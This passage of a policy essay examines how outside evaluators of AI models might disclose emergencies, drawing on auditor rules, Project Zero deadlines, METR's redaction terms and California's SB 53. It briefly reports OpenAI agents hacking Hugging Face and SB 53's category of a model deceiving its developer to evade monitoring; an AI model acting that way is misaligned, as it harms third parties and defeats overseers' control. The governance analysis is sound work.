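2. If the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and the failure is serious enough to affect the audit report or make the auditor resign, the auditor reports directly to the full board.
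3. The company then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, and to send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy does not arrive, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within another business day. Resigning does not release it from this duty.

The company gets a chance to report itself, which protects its dignity and some of its secrets. But it cannot stop the report by doing nothing, because an auditor who doesn't receive a copy of the company's report must make the report instead. The law also protects auditors from private lawsuits over what they say in these reports. An evaluator could follow the same procedure, going first to the owner's safety staff, then to the board, then to a named official.

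Section 10A has weaknesses as a template. The first two stages have no fixed time limit, so a developer planning to launch on Monday could stall until after the launch. The procedure also applies only to illegal acts, and an AI model's ability to plan a blackout may not break any law. Auditors also rarely reach the last stages. The US Government Accountability Office counted only a few dozen reports to the SEC in the section's first seven years or so, a period that included the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The threat of a report may have made companies act earlier, but auditors also have a reason not to look too hard, because they depend on their clients for fees.

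In December 2026, two AI companies publicly announced a discovery that they had already reported to the US government. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the government promptly and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". The statement named no algorithm and withheld both the methods and the exact dates of discovery, but it recommended moving quickly to the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

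How much Anthropic disclosed seems to have depended on who was exposed. In July, it had described in detail its attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

The statement is only a partial precedent, because the companies were disclosing findings about their own models and no outside evaluator had to overrule anyone. It came at the end of a confusing week. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that Anthropic had announced a different, impractical attack on post-quantum encryption on the Monday. On the Wednesday, the National Security Agency called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately, while a separate government statement said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and the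 price of bitcoin plunged. An emergency clause can reduce such confusion by naming one person to speak for everyone.

Some dangers affect more than one company's model, so rival developers may need to be told, even if the owner is reluctant. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and that the non-disclosure agreements in current bug-bounty programs leave it unclear whether a researcher who reports it to one company may tell the others. They want these agreements to allow reports to governments and other affected developers. They also propose a clearinghouse that would notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, similarly ask developers to coordinate on flaws that transfer between systems.

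Simultaneous notice is fairer and faster than going through Section 10A's stages. But it also means many more people know the secret, and the PHP embargo shows how it can then get out. In the substation case, the panel could ask other developers to test whether their models can plan attacks on infrastructure, without saying which model prompted the request. If there are only three developers, though, the other two will probably guess whose model it was.

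The public can get a warning without the details. Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, would publish the vendor, product and dates within about a week of reporting a flaw. This works because such reports are routine. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed more than 40 open reports in early November 2026, so one more causes little alarm. A notice that an evaluator had declared an emergency over a named model would be far more conspicuous. The panel could instead publish a yearly count of emergencies to show how often evaluators use the clause without identifying any one model.

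### How long the owner gets

Software researchers set deadlines because a vendor without one may never fix the flaw. Under Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team publishes the details 90 days after telling the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. It plans to cut the wait to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. If it finds evidence that attackers are using a flaw against users, it waits seven days. It can also delay publication to prevent very widespread harm, but it publicly records each exception and has granted five in 12 years.

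Until November 2026, Project Zero gave vendors that fixed a flaw in time 30 more days for users to install the update. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that AI has undermined this arrangement because attackers find the same flaws sooner and can work out a flaw from its fix almost as soon as the fix appears. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

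If attackers have a 1% chance each day of finding a flaw on their own, they have a 60% chance of finding it within 90 days but only a 26% chance within 30. That lower risk favours a short deadline only if the vendor can meet it. Project Zero listed 57 flaws from 2026 as dealt with by 3 November. Vendors had taken 30 days or less for 19 of them, and 60 days or less for 36. Because 38 took more than 30 days, a 30-day rule would have exposed them before there was a fix, unless the vendors had worked faster.

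They might well have worked faster, since they knew they had 90 days. But another six flaws had passed the deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Vendors also told Silvanovich that some of them might stop trying if they could not meet a deadline, and that a strict one would make them put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious flaws. Project Zero is shortening the period in stages partly for these reasons.

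How long the owner of an AI model should get depends on whether the model has been released. An owner that has not launched can protect outsiders at once by delaying the launch, so it doesn't need 90 days before an official is told. If the owner has already published the weights for anyone to download, no deadline will lead to a fix, and the time is better spent protecting the substations. Outsiders cannot probe a secret model for the same ability, but a long delay is still risky because another developer may reach that ability independently, as the two companies did with cryptography.

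Publishing the details is also less useful here than for software. Once users can install a fix, an account of the flaw helps other programmers avoid the same mistake. The electricity company can't patch its substations, and replacing large transformers takes a long time. When the owner's time runs out, the evaluator should therefore be free to disclose that it found a grave danger and how the owner responded, but not how the attack works.

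The PHP team released its security fix earlier than planned because news of the flaws leaked. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) gives the dates. Researchers from several companies reported the more serious flaw on 27 August, and developers finished the fix on 18 October. The security companies expected to speak publicly on Thursday 22 October. On Tuesday 20 October someone posted the news anonymously on a forum, screenshots spread, and the company watchTowr confirmed that the flaws were real. The PHP team then moved its release up to Wednesday 21 October. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the person who posted had not known of any restrictions.

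It is unclear how much damage the leak itself did. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a successful attack by a suspected China-linked group, but attackers could have learned as much from the published fix. The clearer harm was bad advice. Daubois writes that the rumours were right about the flaws being serious, but that the most often repeated precaution did nothing about the worse flaw. None of the write-ups Daubois read mentioned the stopgap that the official notice put first.

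The parties to an AI test should therefore write a public message on the first day of an emergency that tells people how to protect themselves, and keep it ready in case the news leaks. For the substations, the message might give electricity companies a number to call and leave out how a model chooses its targets.

### What invoking the clause should cost

The burden of using the clause, like the penalty for an open breach, has to deter a hostile evaluator without silencing an honest one. The political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner studied a similar problem in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Many trade agreements have an escape clause, which lets a government temporarily restrict imports when it is under intense pressure from a domestic industry. In return, the government accepts a burden, such as compensating its trading partners.

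A simplified version of their model has three quantities: g, what a government gains by using the escape clause this year; p, the agreed price of using it; and L, what the government would lose if the agreement collapsed. When p is less than L, the government keeps to the agreement if g is less than p and pays to use the clause if g is greater than p. The agreement survives in both cases. When p is greater than L, no government will pay, and one under enough pressure will break the agreement.

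Suppose L is 50. If the penalty for using the escape clause were 5, governments would use it constantly and the agreement would be nearly worthless, while a penalty of 80 would make the clause unusable. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that the best penalty lies between these extremes. They also find that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach and longer-lasting. For a release policy, this means that an evaluator must lose less by using the clause than by openly breaching the agreement. Otherwise an evaluator determined to speak has no reason to use the clause and accept its limits on what to disclose and to whom.

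AI evaluation only partly fits their assumptions. They assume two similar countries that deal with each other repeatedly, so that each may need the clause one day. Two states that inspect each other's models nearly fit this description, but a nonprofit and a company do not, since only the nonprofit would ever invoke the clause. Disclosing a secret also can't be undone later, unlike imposing a tariff.

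The most important difference is that a government escaping a trade rule gets the political benefit itself, while most of the benefit of a warning goes to people other than the evaluator. Suppose a limited disclosure costs the owner 20 and the evaluator must compensate the owner in full. If the evaluator receives only 1% of the public benefit, it will warn only when the warning is worth more than 2,000 to the public. Requiring full compensation would therefore prevent many worthwhile warnings.

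The economists Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos recommend a limit instead of a price in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006). They imagine people who must divide an income y between spending c now and saving the rest. How much they need to spend, θ, becomes clear only later, and nobody else can check it. Beforehand they want to maximise

θu(c) + w(y − c),

where u is the value of spending and w is the value of saving. When the moment comes, temptation makes them maximise θu(c) + βw(y − c) instead, with β below 1, so they save too little. Under a condition on how the needs are distributed, the best rule is a cap on spending, with complete freedom below it. Fines do not improve on it.

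In an evaluation, c would be how much the evaluator discloses, θ the severity of the danger, and β the weight the evaluator gives to the owner's secrets, as a share of what the parties agreed they deserved. An evaluator with a β of 0.8 who faces a danger of severity 60 discloses as much as would be right for a severity of 60/0.8 = 75. Let t be the severity at which the cap begins to bind. Everyone facing a danger worse than t discloses the same amount, so the cap should suit the average danger in that group:

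t/β = the average severity of dangers above t.

Suppose severities are spread evenly from 0 to 100. With a β of 0.8, t is about 67, and the cap allows the disclosure that suits a severity of 83. With a β of 0.5, which a rival might have, t is 33, and the cap allows the disclosure that suits a severity of 67. The cap should therefore be tighter when the evaluator cares less about the owner's secrets.

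This argument for the two-sentence limit suggested earlier assumes that dangers are spread evenly. Real dangers are not, and a few could be thousands of times worse than the rest. Suppose the dangers above any given level are on average five times as bad as that level. By the same formula, a cap then helps only if β is below 0.2, so even a fairly biased evaluator should have no limit. Since nobody wants to give a rival unlimited discretion, someone else has to be able to lift the cap in the worst cases.

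Amador and colleagues also assume that the decision-maker is tempted to err in only one direction. That fits a rival, which is tempted to disclose too much, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract may disclose too little and would need a minimum instead of a cap. They assume, too, that nobody can check how great the need is. In an evaluation, the panel can read at least part of the transcript, so it can lift the cap when the evidence justifies it.

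Together, the two models suggest that an evaluator should be able to make a small disclosure alone and with little burden, but should need the panel's consent for anything larger. The burden can be effort and a risk to the evaluator's reputation. For example, an evaluator might have to sign a written statement of its reasons, and might lose the right to act alone after the panel has rejected several of its claims. Heavy penalties should apply only to deliberate deception, because most alarms will be false even if every evaluator is honest.

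### A sample clause

For the test with four hazard ratings, the emergency clause might read:

1. The evaluator may invoke this clause if it has evidence that the model is likely to contribute to more than 100 deaths and the permitted ratings do not convey the danger. It may not do so for a finding whose main effect is to give one state or company an advantage over another.
2. The evaluator immediately gives its evidence and signed reasons to the owner's head of safety, one named board member and the panel. It may leave out the test questions when it writes to the owner.
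3. The panel has three members, whom the parties appointed before the test. It votes within 24 hours, and two votes decide. If it does not vote in time, the answer is yes.
4. After a yes, the owner has 24 hours to inform the named official and send the evaluator a copy. If no copy arrives, the evaluator may send the official two sentences stating the kind of target and the urgency.
5. If the evidence shows that someone is preparing a particular attack, the evaluator may tell the official at once whatever is needed to stop it. It informs the owner and the panel within the hour.
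6. Only the panel may approve a wider disclosure, including a warning to other developers. It keeps a public message ready in case word leaks.
7. Ninety days after a yes, the evaluator may publish the fact that it found a grave danger and an account of the owner's response. It may never publish the method of attack.
8. An honest invocation carries no fine. After two rejections in a year, the evaluator needs one panel member's signature to invoke the clause again. If the panel finds that the evaluator knowingly misled it, the evaluator pays the agreed damages and loses access.

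If the evaluator's staff read the substation plans at 9 a.m. on Monday, the official will know by about 9 a.m. on Wednesday unless the panel votes no. Item 5 covers the contractor who plans to disable a substation on Friday, so the evaluator can call immediately. In a sealed run, the panel would receive the alarm directly from the enclave and open the evidence with its shares of the key. The 24 hours would start then.

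The word "likely" in item 1 will cause the most argument. If the owner promises not to launch the model, the panel has to decide whether deaths are still likely, and its answer depends on how much it trusts the promise.

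## What current AI evaluation agreements let an evaluator say

An evaluator whose contract has no emergency clause has to fall back on its ordinary rights to publish. AI companies and their evaluators argued about those rights throughout the autumn of 2026. METR's agreements are the easiest to study, because METR prints the redaction terms at the top of its recent reports. (Redaction is the removal of passages before publication at the model owner's demand.)

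### Who may publish, redact or delay

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

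Evaluators can also leak information by accident. METR mentions two security incidents from 2026 on its *Updates* page. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's computer systems, but METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

Another person told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which can lead to arguments and redactions. Bucknall and colleagues write this overlap as Pₘ ∩ Rₑ.

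*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, findings and publications. It reserves the right to approve what new evaluators publish until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports, but it normally cuts confidential details and lets reviewers disclose that the cuts were substantial. Under Anthropic's right of approval, a new evaluator that found the substation plans could not publish anything about them without the company's consent.

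Accounts of the contracts that Reuters saw contradict each other. Stan writes that one contract lets review firms publish confidential details without the company's consent, while Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) describes contracts that forbid this. Radar Digital's version seems more likely, because companies worried about trade secrets would probably not have signed a contract that allowed it.

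On 15 October Anthropic described its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require limited redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic said it could not make everything public because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive.

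OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. A delay could help if OpenAI needs time to protect people before a finding becomes public, but an evaluator facing an urgent danger would need to know whether it may refuse one.

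All these terms concern publication. They would not cover a private call to an official about the substations, which an ordinary confidentiality agreement would forbid unless another term allowed it. No such term appears in METR's redaction statements. The closest thing to one is in Amodei's September proposal, which Gyges (2026) quotes at length in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to "report incidents" as well as check that companies keep their safety commitments, but the quoted passage does not specify who would receive the reports or how soon. The private contracts may be more specific.

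An evaluator's own habits would also hinder a quick call to an official. In *How We Protect Confidential Information*, METR (2026) explains that its staff refer to every secret model by a codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. This is a sensible precaution against slips, but a warning about a codenamed model would be useless to the official unless the caller had permission to say whose model it was, or at least what it could do.

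### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) shows how redaction terms work when the confidential material is also the best evidence. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup came from AI helping with the research. If models do much of the work of building their successors, a company could advance faster than outsiders can check its progress.

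METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

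METR got deeper access than it had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. The table gives METR's estimates as multiples of the earlier rate.

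| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. METR found that most alternative assumptions about that distribution fit the data about equally well. In the past year, Anthropic made little more than a year's worth of progress at its old pace at the low end, and nearly three years' worth at the high end.

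METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Benchmarks may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A reader with only the public evidence could reasonably estimate a figure well below two.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. In informal polls, their average answer was that Anthropic's best internal model had made their personal work about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up experiments 12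 times faster still has to wait for the training runs.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate slightly under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

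The public statement was accurate, like the four "low" ratings in the substation example, but it left readers with the wrong impression. METR corrected that impression with a modest but useful disclosure that its agreement permitted.

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a stronger view from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

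None of this would have met the conditions of the sample emergency clause, because METR had not found that any model was likely to contribute to more than 100 deaths. The assessment tests how the ordinary rules handle a serious but non-urgent finding.

### The right to say that evidence is missing

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the assessment. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, the removed material included the analysis of what might slow further progress. Anthropic said it aimed to remove secrets that might help competitors move faster.

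METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether any of its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It attributes these two rights to the approach to risk assessment it had published on 14 October. It used both, and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

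A redaction statement lets the evaluator tell readers that the published argument is incomplete without revealing the owner's details or breaking its promise. In the terms used for enclaves, the statement is an output schema with three values: the owner redacted nothing, redacted nothing important, or redacted something that a conclusion depends on. It carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. METR's table disclosed much more than this minimum.

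The right also gives the owner a reason to redact less. Without it, readers could not tell a heavily redacted report from a complete one, so they would not know when to criticize the owner for an important cut. Anthropic drew much criticism for its redactions, and Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, requested the unredacted text for a UK parliamentary committee. Anthropic evidently thought that keeping the details secret was worth the criticism. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

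METR had earlier been able to say more about an owner's reasons. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted original and assessed the redactions by four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic had given publicly. In November, according to Brinsa, METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal."

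That reliance is considerable, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even a reader who fully trusted METR's honesty might have interpreted it differently. The November assessment fell well short of the standard Cotra had argued for in September, in a personal capacity, that outside scientists should not have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions.

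Cotra also favored publishing evidence because competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed information in private, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from what is public. Companies resist publishing because competitors can also learn from the same documents how to build more capable models. For example, an account of how Anthropic's models speed up its research might help another company judge the danger, but it might also help that company catch up. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all.

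A redaction statement has two weaknesses in an emergency. It is published with the report, which in METR's case appeared 85 days after the work began. If the report had been the only outlet, a danger found in the first week would have stayed secret for nearly 12 weeks. The statement also reaches people who cannot act on it. Suppose METR had found the substation plans and written that its conclusion about a grave danger depended on redacted evidence. Journalists would have asked questions and Anthropic might have delayed a launch, but the electricity company would not have known to post a guard.

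### Whether METR and Anthropic describe the same engagement

Anthropic's announcement describes limited redactions, but METR says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and that it removed most of the best evidence. If both describe the same agreement, Anthropic understated its power to redact.

They probably describe different arrangements that overlapped. METR began the assessment nine weeks before the announcement and finished it two weeks afterwards. For the assessment, it studied records and held interviews, whereas the six staff in the announcement have access to internal tools, company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The staff numbers don't show whether the arrangements were different, since six people working part-time could easily amount to two and a half full-time staff.

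A third METR project shows how much the terms varied within a few weeks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, though it did neither. The review came out on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's reports. The reviewers explain that Anthropic had engaged them before the announcement, that they had less access than the announcement described, and that they expected different terms in future.

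METR worked under at least two sets of terms at Anthropic that autumn, and probably three. The November redactions are weak evidence that Anthropic broke its October promise, but stronger evidence of how much a company can take out under a right to remove confidential information, however it describes that right. Anyone judging what an evaluator could say about an emergency would need the contract for that project.

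METR's other agreements also differed, as the table shows. Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had redacted from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 and wrote that the redactions had not affected the evaluation's conclusions or tone. Radar Digital reports that METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their write-up of the investigation into the attack on Hugging Face after OpenAI commented on it.

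| METR's work | The company's rights | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of GPT-5 (2025) | Review before publication | METR removed details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report |
| Hugging Face investigation (August 2026) | Removal of non-public information | METR and Redwood found no relevant omissions beyond those they identified |
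| Misalignment review (October 2026) | Veto and redaction | Anthropic used neither |
| Acceleration assessment (November 2026) | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

When a company can veto publication, the absence of redactions offers limited reassurance. Readers see only the reviews the company chose not to veto, and it has little reason to cut passages from a review it is content to publish.

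### The silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of early 2026 covered four companies' internal models, and none of the companies could veto the public report. METR sent each of them a draft a week before publication but did not ask for approval. However, a company could leave the project silently, for any reason, at any time before it approved the release of any of its non-public information.

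METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what METR could disclose. A company could therefore read METR's findings about its own models and then withdraw without the public ever learning that it had taken part.

Suppose 100 companies join such a project and METR has an alarming finding about 20 of them. Of those 20, 15 leave after reading their private reports, and 5 of the other 80 leave for ordinary reasons such as a change of management. METR then reports on the remaining 80 companies, 5 of which have alarming findings. Even if everything METR reports about those companies is accurate, readers would conclude that about 6% of companies have a serious problem, when the true figure among those examined was 20%.

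The invented figures also illustrate why companies want to be able to leave without public disclosure. Of the 20 that left, 15 had an alarming finding. If METR published all 20 names, readers could correctly infer a 75% chance that any one of them was hiding something, and that suspicion would also harm the five that left for ordinary reasons. Some companies might refuse to join on those terms.

METR could publish the number of withdrawals without the names. That would correct the reader's estimate in a project with 100 companies, but with only five or six leading developers, people would soon guess who had left. Readers know that four companies stayed until the end of the actual pilot, but they cannot know whether a fifth joined and then withdrew.

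A company that can leave the project silently can block an emergency warning in the public report. If it read about the substation plans in its private report, it could leave, and METR could no longer use the public report to warn anyone. A better rule would let a company leave but keep any emergency clause in force afterward.

METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and said that it noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admitted that its need for good relationships with companies had affected the pilot's design, including the silent exit, and how hard it had pushed back on redactions. In some cases it had left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

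### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on what employees are willing to tell it, and a release policy that binds only the evaluator does not protect those employees. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

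OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

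Both accounts may be partly true. A company can allow its staff to speak to an evaluator and still forbid them to send certain documents or use certain channels. To judge whether OpenAI punished the researchers for being careless or for being candid, outsiders would need to know what they sent and what the rules said at the time. OpenAI's relationship with METR continued after the dismissals, and a month later OpenAI named METR as one of four assessors.

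Whatever the reason, other employees may have become more cautious. An evaluator reading the substation plans would want to ask an engineer whether the model's safeguards were on during the test and when the company planned to launch it. If the engineer feared being fired for answering, the evaluator would have less information when deciding whether to declare an emergency, and would be more likely to declare a false one or miss a real one. An emergency clause should therefore let named employees answer the evaluator's questions about a declared emergency, and should protect those who answer honestly.

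### Doubts about METR's independence

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is not independent enough, it has too few staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the law would generally consider an accountant to have a conflict of interest after living with or dating the people being audited.

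METR defends its independence partly by saying that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. It is funded by donations, mostly from foundations and individuals, and a small contract with the European AI Office. It does get significant free access to companies' models, and it says that it discloses any conflicts it cannot remove. This answers the suspicion that companies could buy METR's conclusions, but not the worry that friendships could influence them.

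METR's published findings are a better defence, because they include criticisms that an evaluator that only wanted to please its host would be unlikely to publish. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised Anthropic's survey of how staff used its models, citing problems that included the sample size and the framing of the questions. The November reviews questioned Anthropic's public wording and said that the company might have crossed its own warning threshold.

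Gyges's point about revocable access is harder to answer. METR can be honest about what it has seen and still be unable to insist on seeing more. The comparison with bank examiners fails here because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. As a reader commented under METR's summary of the *Frontier Risk Report*, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That may have become less true since AI companies began promising the public outside assessment, because ending METR's access would now embarrass them.

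In an emergency, revocable access would mainly affect evaluators' willingness to give a warning. METR's staff could call an official before Anthropic knew about it, and Anthropic could not undo the call. But they would know that calling might end their access to a company whose future models could be even more dangerous. Conscientious evaluators might therefore keep quiet about a moderately serious danger so that they could still detect later ones. Outsiders could not distinguish that choice from timidity.

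### Rival states and enclaves

METR's agreements are between American companies and an American nonprofit, so they offer little guidance on what would happen if two rival states tested each other's models in enclaves.

METR's staff read Anthropic's secrets, and Anthropic then used redaction to stop them from passing those secrets to competitors. Redaction wouldn't work if the evaluator worked for a competitor, because the competitor's staff would already have read the secrets. The owner would have to limit what the evaluator could read, which is the reason for using an enclave.

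A redaction statement also gives readers no information about a sealed run that releases only four ratings, because such a run always withholds all of its evidence. The statement is informative in METR's reports because companies only sometimes remove important evidence. The code could be more useful if the examiner used it to report whether the four ratings fairly conveyed what it had seen, but it would then be an alarm code, with all the problems of designing one.

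Readers believe METR's statement about missing evidence because METR has a reputation to lose and no obvious wish to harm Anthropic. A hostile state could declare that hidden evidence showed a grave danger, and the owner could refute it only by revealing the evidence. The owner's government would probably dismiss the statement as propaganda even if it were true.

Tests between rival companies would be somewhat closer to this case. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that the two companies nearly agreed to test each other's models. Such a deal would show what competitors will let each other see and say. But if one company misused what it learned, the other could sue it in an American court, and two governments would have no equivalent remedy.

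## When the law permits or compels disclosure

A release policy between companies is a contract, and a contract usually cannot override a statute. If the law requires a developer to report a danger, its promise of confidentiality does not excuse silence. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, however, a state cannot cite its own laws to justify breaking a treaty, although its courts may still punish an inspector who broke those laws by obeying the treaty.

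A law can require reporting, protect people who choose to report, or let an official body demand documents, and it may well do one without the others. California, for example, lets any member of the public report an AI incident, but the same statute does not protect an outside evaluator whose report breaks a contract.

### Duties to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to frontier developers, meaning those that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four things count as incidents:

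1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A test result alone will rarely qualify, because the first three definitions require actual harm. The fourth can apply before anyone is hurt, but it covers only deception against the developer and excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. A model that deceived its developer during an unrelated biology test might still qualify, but one that fooled only the outside evaluator would not.

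The substation plans also fall outside the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, and a blackout lasting months could easily reach that. But the harm must also come from a model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Advising people who then wreck substations by hand is none of these. The statute has almost the same gap as the four-hazard schema, so even a real blackout might not be reportable.

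The first prominent test of the law came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. An attack that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage could qualify only under the fourth definition. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify* that the state will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends expanding incident reporting and letting the state order an immediate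 shutdown in an emergency.

Test results can also reach the state through routine reporting. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. It also forbids frontier developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An owner that learned of a biological-weapons danger from an evaluator could therefore not keep telling the public that the risk was low.

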